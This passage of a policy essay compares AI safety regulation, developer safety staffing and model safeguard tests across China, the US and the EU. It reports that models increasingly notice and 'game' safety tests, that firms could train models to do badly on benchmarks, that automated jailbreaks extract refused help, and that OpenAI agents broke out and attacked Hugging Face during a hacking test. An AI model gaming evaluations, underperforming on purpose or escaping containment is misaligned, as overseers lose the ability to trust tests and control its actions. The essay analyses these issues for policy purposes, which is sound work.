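- On sensitive biology questions, it answered less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the US models, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether the biology answers were correct.

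SaferAI, which Campos founded, got a similar result. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. GLM-5.2's refusals in CAISI's test show that it has some safeguards, but they seem to depend on the user stating a harmful purpose.

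In July 2026, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The leading US models averaged 28.5 steps, but the testers had switched off some of those models' safeguards, so the comparison covers only how well the models can hack.

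In September 2025, NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, found that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the US models it tested. GLM-5.2's resistance to public jailbreaks suggests that some Chinese safeguards have improved since then, although the two tests used different requests.

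Chinese models can be much stricter about politics. For *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only whether each request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Four Chinese models refused 86 percent of the requests about China, 24 percent of those about foreign democracies and 28.5 percent of those about invented places. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 helped organise a petition in a Canadian city but refused when the researchers substituted Chinese cities.

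CAISI also included Kimi K2.6 in its security and safeguard tests, where it and the other Chinese models answered sensitive biology questions even more readily than GLM-5.2 did. Strict refusal of political questions therefore doesn't seem to imply strict refusal of biology questions. The comparison is imperfect, because CAISI ran downloaded weights on its own servers, while Liu and colleagues also counted blocks by a company's online service as refusals.

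Frequent refusals can also be easy to bypass. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues used an automated attack on requests that the Chinese models had first refused in English, and obtained the requested help in 74.5 percent of cases. Claude and Gemini resisted the attack much better, although they were not the models that had initially refused most often. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

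### What the comparisons cannot show about regulation

The tests can't establish that Chinese law produces politically cautious but otherwise dangerous models, or that Western law produces safer ones. Liu and colleagues point out that models from different countries also differ in training data, design and their developers' own choices.

One study shows that a comparison of countries can depend heavily on which models are tested. The researchers matched 58 politically harmful requests with 58 other harmful requests of similar severity and put them to four Chinese and four US models. The difference between Chinese and US refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests. But about a quarter of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four gave a difference at least as large. When the researchers left out two US models, the 18.4-point difference almost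 disappeared.

US models also refused 23 percent of the lawful political requests about China and almost none of those about other places. Chinese content rules probably don't explain this, since they bind companies that serve the public in mainland China. Some Chinese models criticise the Chinese government. For example, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash answered "yes" when asked whether China violates human rights (Ozerov, 2026, *How pro-China are Chinese models?*). A user of a filtered service in China might get a different answer.

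Whether a model is open-weight may matter more than where it comes from. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the strongest US models generally are not. SecureBio tested 52 models and found that even the most cautious open-weight model refused less than half of the dangerous biology questions, while the most cautious model overall refused almost all of them. CAISI tested the US models with the filters their developers provide to the public, but added no filters to the Chinese ones. This is a fair test of what an attacker could download, but it doesn't measure the safeguards Z.ai's customers encounter.

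The timing also makes it hard to attribute the gap between 94 and 8 percent to US law. NIST found the gap before SB 53 took effect and almost a year before the European Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The US developers had therefore built strong safeguards before either law could penalise them, though they may have been preparing for regulation.

Grades from outside reviewers are also inconclusive. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud C- for current harms, better than Meta's D- and xAI's F. It gave both Chinese companies F for risk assessment, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received C+. Reviewers for the institute's earlier *AI Safety Index* (2025) praised Chinese companies for practices that domestic rules require, such as content labelling and incident reporting. These results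 are consistent with companies concentrating on the harms their government regulates, but Mistral AI, which is based in the EU, received F for both current harms and risk assessment in 2026.

Published test results are a weak basis for comparing safety testing by Chinese and US developers. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine Chinese companies. Only 31 had published safety results that SemiAnalysis could match to the model, and only nine had them by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent figure for US developers.

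Safety tests are becoming less reliable because models increasingly recognise them. A model that behaves better when it notices a test could appear safer than it is. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never noticing a test to noticing nearly as often as US models.

A better study would follow the same developer before and after a new rule. China may soon provide a case. In October 2026, its Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have since released models with weaker offensive hacking abilities. Testers could give Moonshot's Kimi K3 and the later K3.1 Pro the same tasks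 and measure the change. They would still have to separate the effect of the proposed ban from other pressures, such as reports in the same month that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

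## Judging whether the required staff lower catastrophic risk

An evaluator who works only on pathogens or loss of control does little to prevent a disaster if managers ignore the results. Four questions help an outsider judge whether a developer's safety staff can affect what it does:

- Can they delay or stop a release? A team that can only advise makes a difference when managers are already willing to listen.
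- Are they independent of product goals? Someone whose promotion depends on a launch has a reason to read an unclear test result as a safe one.
- Do they have access and computing power? Evaluators need the unreleased model, including a version without its safeguards, and enough computing power to test it properly.
- Does anyone outside the company check their work? Without a check, the public has only the company's word on everything else.

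None of these questions is about team size, because five evaluators who can delay a launch may lower catastrophic risk more than fifty who only write reports.

Measure 8.1 of the EU's Code provides for an independent executive, and the Code also calls for access, computing power and outside evaluators. Signatories may release a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, but each company decides for itself whether they are. SB 53 mostly requires developers to describe their arrangements.

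Few developers clearly give anyone the power to stop a release. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index noted that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a launch without the executives' agreement. Meta's framework gives the board no power over releases, and xAI's does not say who decides on them. The reviewers also found almost no genuinely independent review of developers' safety tests. Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that requires independent audits, so outside checks may become more common.

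Companies can easily promise computing power for safety research, but it is hard to verify that they provide it. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to spend a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then on research into controlling superintelligent AI over the next four years. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. Gan (2026) explains in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that it is harder to distinguish safety research from work that makes models more capable.

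Gan also simulates a developer that gives 5 percent of its computing power to safety research and faces a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, cuts that chance to 51 percent. These percentages depend on the scenario's assumptions and aren't forecasts. But if computing power matters even half as much in reality, a law that adds safety staff without giving them computing power may achieve little.

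### Three decisions from 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required stricter safeguards before the company could release a model that might help people make biological weapons. In May 2025, the company could not rule out that a new model had this ability, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. They included classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop them.

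In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that reached the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53. The group said the framework required safeguards against deception and sabotage at that level, and that OpenAI did not seem to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI had explained its reading in the safety report it published with the model.

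The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began as a safety test of hacking skills, a risk that the EU's Code requires developers to assess. State attorneys general wrote in a letter that the intrusion lasted several days and involved more than 17,000 actions (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They cited a Reuters report whose sources said OpenAI did not notice for a week. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI's agents had been breaking out for months before the attack, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days.

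The table applies the four questions to each decision.

| Question | Anthropic's safeguards, May 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | OpenAI's hacking test, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could staff delay or stop it? | Yes, in effect: the policy made the safeguards a condition of release | Unclear: OpenAI released the model under its own reading of the rule | Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack in time |
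| Were they independent of product goals? | Partly: Anthropic wrote the rule and judged whether it applied | Unclear: OpenAI wrote the rule and decided what it meant | Not public |
| Did they have access and computing power? | Enough to build and run the classifiers | Not public | They had the models without the usual filters, but not a secure place to test them |
| Did anyone outside check? | Mostly self-reported | A watchdog compared OpenAI's published documents | The victim detected the intrusion |

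A safety rule clearly changed a release in only one of the three decisions, Anthropic's, which came before either SB 53 or the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. In the Codex dispute, SB 53 gave outsiders grounds to challenge OpenAI, but the company could answer that it knew best what its own words meant.

The Hugging Face attack shows that safety tests can be dangerous. A coalition of attorneys general said the attack demonstrated OpenAI's failure to test its technology responsibly, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. If a law leads developers to run more hacking tests without better containment, the extra evaluators could raise the risk.

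### Protection from commercial pressure

Supporters of legal duties argue that competition leads companies to neglect safety. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that a developer pays for safety research up front, while its rivals share the benefits. Each developer also fears losing customers to a faster competitor. A safety team in such a company must keep competing with the product team for time and computing power. If the law requires every competitor to run the same tests, the safety team no longer has to persuade the company to run them before each launch.

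Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation.

Opponents of regulation argue that it would slow a country down and let its rivals take the lead. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, answers that leads in AI don't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so a country that drops its safeguards gives up lasting protection for a brief advantage. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a permanent lead, but it is less persuasive to a government that believes a few months could be decisive.

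The companies' recent behaviour only partly supports the case for law. According to the Future of Life Institute, five developers published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Over a similar period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped their promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. This would make sense if the law affects the documents it requires but has little effect on voluntary promises.

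### Symbolic compliance

Sceptics expect companies to create the required posts and then carry on as before. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the best-known theory of how this happens, beginning with her 1992 article *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*. She studied how employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but left many of their obligations unclear.

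In Edelman's account, employers responded to this uncertainty with visible signs of compliance, such as equal opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers spread these among companies as good practice. Judges then began to accept them as evidence that an employer treated people fairly. By then, employers had largely decided what the law required, whether or not their offices reduced discrimination.

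In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested the last step using more than 1,000 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly deferred to such offices and procedures, often without asking whether they worked.

AI law meets the same conditions. The Code calls for "appropriate" resources without specifying a number, and developers write their own frameworks. A small group of lawyers, consultants and former regulators could easily set the norm for safety departments. If the AI Office then checks only whether a company has such a department, Edelman's theory predicts that developers will build departments that pass the check. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute likewise warned that new laws would matter only if regulators enforced them rigorously and didn't let them become box-ticking exercises.

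Evidence from employment law is more encouraging than the theory might suggest. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) compared diversity programmes at 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and black people in management. The largest increases followed when employers made someone responsible for results, for example by appointing diversity staff or a task force. Training also worked better in those workplaces. Employers who appointed such staff may have been more committed to begin with, but the study is good evidence that a compliance post can have more than a symbolic effect.

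Research on banks points in two directions:

- Ellul and Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), rated American bank holding companies on how powerful and independent their risk managers were, using signs such as the chief risk officer's rank and pay. Banks with higher ratings before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans during it and less exposure to extreme losses.
- Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), found that banks used more of the new, risky derivatives after they appointed chief risk officers. They suggest that other managers became less careful because risk now seemed to be someone else's job.

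These findings are compatible if having a risk officer matters less than how much authority the officer has. Both studies mostly cover years before the law required large American banks to have a chief risk officer, a requirement introduced after the 2008 crisis.

A bank can have risk officers and still commit widespread misconduct, as Wells Fargo did. Between 2009 and 2016, its employees may have opened as many as 3.5 million accounts without customers' permission to meet sales targets. An investigation by the bank's independent directors found that the retail division's risk officer reported mainly to the head of that division, who was responsible for the sales. In 2018, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing until it improved its controls, a restriction that lasted seven years.

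A frontier developer that put its evaluators under the head of product would repeat Wells Fargo's mistake. An AI regulator would also find this mistake harder to notice, because customers eventually complain about fake accounts, while the first visible harm from a badly tested model might be severe.

### Keeping to the letter of the law

A company can also avoid hiring safety staff by arranging its business so that the strictest duties don't apply. Legal scholars call this avoision (a blend of "avoidance" and "evasion"), which means conduct that keeps to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. Yew and colleagues give the example of Chrysler, which designed a 2001-model car so that American regulators would class it as a light truck and apply looser environmental rules.

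They look for similar openings in the AI Act. Several could affect how many evaluators and risk officers a developer needs:

- It could keep a model's training below the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. One method is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one and can become nearly as capable with much less computing. Another is to spread the training over so many devices that nobody can easily count the operations.
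- It could choose benchmarks that make a model look weak, or train the model to do badly on them. Volkswagen did something similar when it fitted cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests.
- It could describe commercial work as scientific research, which the Act exempts, and later use the results in products.

If a developer distilled its flagship into a model that took 9 × 10^24 operations to train, the Act would not presume that the smaller model poses systemic risk. If the developer sold only that model in the EU, it might not need a team to evaluate it. The Commission can still place a model in the stricter category because of its capabilities, but it first has to find out what the model can do.

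These are predictions, and Yew and colleagues acknowledge that they found little evidence of companies doing this under the AI Act. They rely mainly on examples from other industries. Frontier developers also have reasons not to try, because they sell their models partly on high benchmark scores and would risk a fine for giving misleading information if they hid a model's abilities from the Commission. Companies just below the frontier are probably more tempted to avoid the threshold.

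Yew and colleagues suggest closing these gaps with technical standards that specify how to count operations in distributed training and which benchmarks to use. They also suggest having independent organisations carry out risk assessments. This would move some safety jobs from developers to those organisations.

### When developers write their own rules

SB 53 requires large developers to follow frameworks that they write themselves and can later loosen. The best-documented case of loosening is version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

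Anthropic had described its earlier policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if it couldn't build those safeguards in time. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new version removes this language. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protection against the theft of model weights by hostile states, for example, changed from a commitment to a recommendation. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

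Anthropic gives three main reasons for the change:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger line. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, which meant that it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing didn't prove that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results.
- Governments had moved slowly and had come to put competitiveness ahead of safety.
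- The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND had judged that the highest level of security for model weights was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. According to Williams and Freund, it also argued that the old policy discouraged the company from declaring a model dangerous, because doing so could force an expensive pause.

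Critics object most to the change's effect on other companies. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If each company may relax its safeguards when its rivals do, all of them can end up with weaker ones. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that appears to be eroding before governments have put a durable alternative in place.

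Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, share some of this concern. A company would face more public outcry for breaking a public promise to pause than for publishing a report that admits high risk and justifies the release anyway. But they came to view the revision more favourably than they had at first. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and the old policy already contained an escape clause that let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.

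The new policy adds a public list of safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports also cover models used only inside the company if those models pose significant extra risks. But Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and the policy requires outside review of the reports only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff or amount of investment for its safety goals, and required board approval to release especially capable models. Unlike the promise to pause, these are commitments Anthropic could keep whatever its competitors did.

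The law did little to prevent the change. Anthropic meets its legal duties partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so California probably could not have used SB 53 to enforce the promise to pause. Enforcement may even discourage bold promises, because a cautious lawyer would limit the legal document to what the company is sure to do and leave anything more ambitious in a voluntary one.

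Frequent changes also make outside checks harder. By 26 May 2026, Anthropic had put three further versions of its policy into effect. Some revision is sensible when the technology changes this fast, and Williams and Freund welcome it. But anyone checking whether Anthropic followed its policy in April first has to find out which version applied.

### Duplicated duties

Some industry critics accept the need for safety work but object to reporting the same work to several regulators. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. On this view, an engineer who rewrites the same test results for the EU, California and New York has less time to look for dangerous flaws.

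The paperwork seems to take little staff time relative to the size of a large developer's safety staff. In the worked example, documentation and legal work for the EU and California takes 2.3 FTE, equal to about 2 percent of the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai counted at Anthropic. The burden could still be serious if it falls on the few specialists who understand the results. Common reporting forms would remove much of that burden without removing any tests.

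Smaller developers have a stronger complaint, because they must do much of the same work with fewer people. Large companies may even benefit from this disadvantage. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, but a year later, after the Hugging Face attack, it called for a tougher version. An expert told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might want to help prevent a catastrophe, but that stricter rules could also protect its lead by hindering competitors.

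### Present harms and speculative ones

Others think the law directs safety staff towards the wrong dangers. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), a response to the first draft of the Code, criticised the draft's list of systemic risks as narrow and partly speculative. The company argued that recent research showed AI-assisted weapons to be a remote concern, and that loss of control had no clear definition or explanation of how it would happen.

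Hugging Face expected more harm from careless use of AI on a large scale. Faulty AI-written code could cause a worldwide outage like the one that followed a failed update by the security company CrowdStrike in 2024, or an unreliable system could wrongly decide who receives unemployment benefits. It warned that developers who put most of their effort into remote dangers would leave too few resources for these better-evidenced ones.

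According to the comments, industry influence was also a problem because several large developers had already published frameworks on weapons and similar risks and could easily agree to rules on those subjects. People outside the industry then had to fight harder for attention to the harms that affected them. In 2026, one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers similarly called the prevailing focus out of touch with real risks, including deaths.

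People who prioritize catastrophic risk argue that even an unlikely disaster can matter. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an event that kills a million people averages 1,000 deaths a year, which would justify employing many evaluators even if nothing happened in most years. But nobody can measure the probability confidently, so the calculation is a reason to employ some specialists but can't be used to determine how many.

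Loss of control has also become less speculative since 2024. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The attack was far from a catastrophe, but it is a concrete example of models acting outside their developer's control.

Work on catastrophic risk and work on protecting users draw on the same money more than on the same people. A specialist in pathogens can't easily take over the care of suicidal chatbot users, and a psychologist can't test a model for hacking skills. A law that requires one kind of work therefore reduces the other mainly if the company's safety budget is fixed.

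### Independent ratings of developers

If legal duties strongly improved safety, developers under stricter laws should get better ratings, other things being equal. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is the broadest recent rating of company practice. Seven experts graded nine developers in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June.

| Developer | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Published a safety framework | Answered the institute's survey |
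|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No | No |
| Mistral AI | F | 0.33 | No | No |

The scores don't follow legal exposure closely. The five American developers face broadly the same EU and Californian rules, but Anthropic scored four times as high as xAI. Meta, which refused to sign the EU's Code, rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI, which agreed to the Code's safety chapter, fell from fourth to seventh.

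The institute drew attention to Mistral's last place because the EU leads in AI regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said he was very disappointed, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral replied that the index did not suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify. Mistral's score is weak evidence about EU law, because Mistral is no more exposed to the AI Act than OpenAI, which also sells in the EU, and the Commission could not yet fine either company when the institute collected its evidence.

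The reviewers thought the three Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. But DeepSeek scored only about half as high as Z.ai under the same national rules.

The index partly measures how open companies are. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, but a company with good practices would score badly if it kept them secret. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it. It also campaigns on the issue, and in 2023 it called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. However, outside experts give the grades.

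Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to make four American models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, but attacks costing less than $300 defeated those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind had come third in the institute's index, so a fairly good rating for company practice didn't guarantee strong safeguards.

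Differences this large between companies under similar laws suggest that the law still leaves a lot up to each developer. Regulators could tighten it without waiting for new research by requiring defences that leading developers already use. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard made up entirely of such defences.

Two more ratings appeared in December 2026. Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reports that a tracker from the security company Gray Swan found large differences in how models behave when they act as agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Both ratings cover how models behave, so a developer could score well even if its safety staff had no power to stop a launch.
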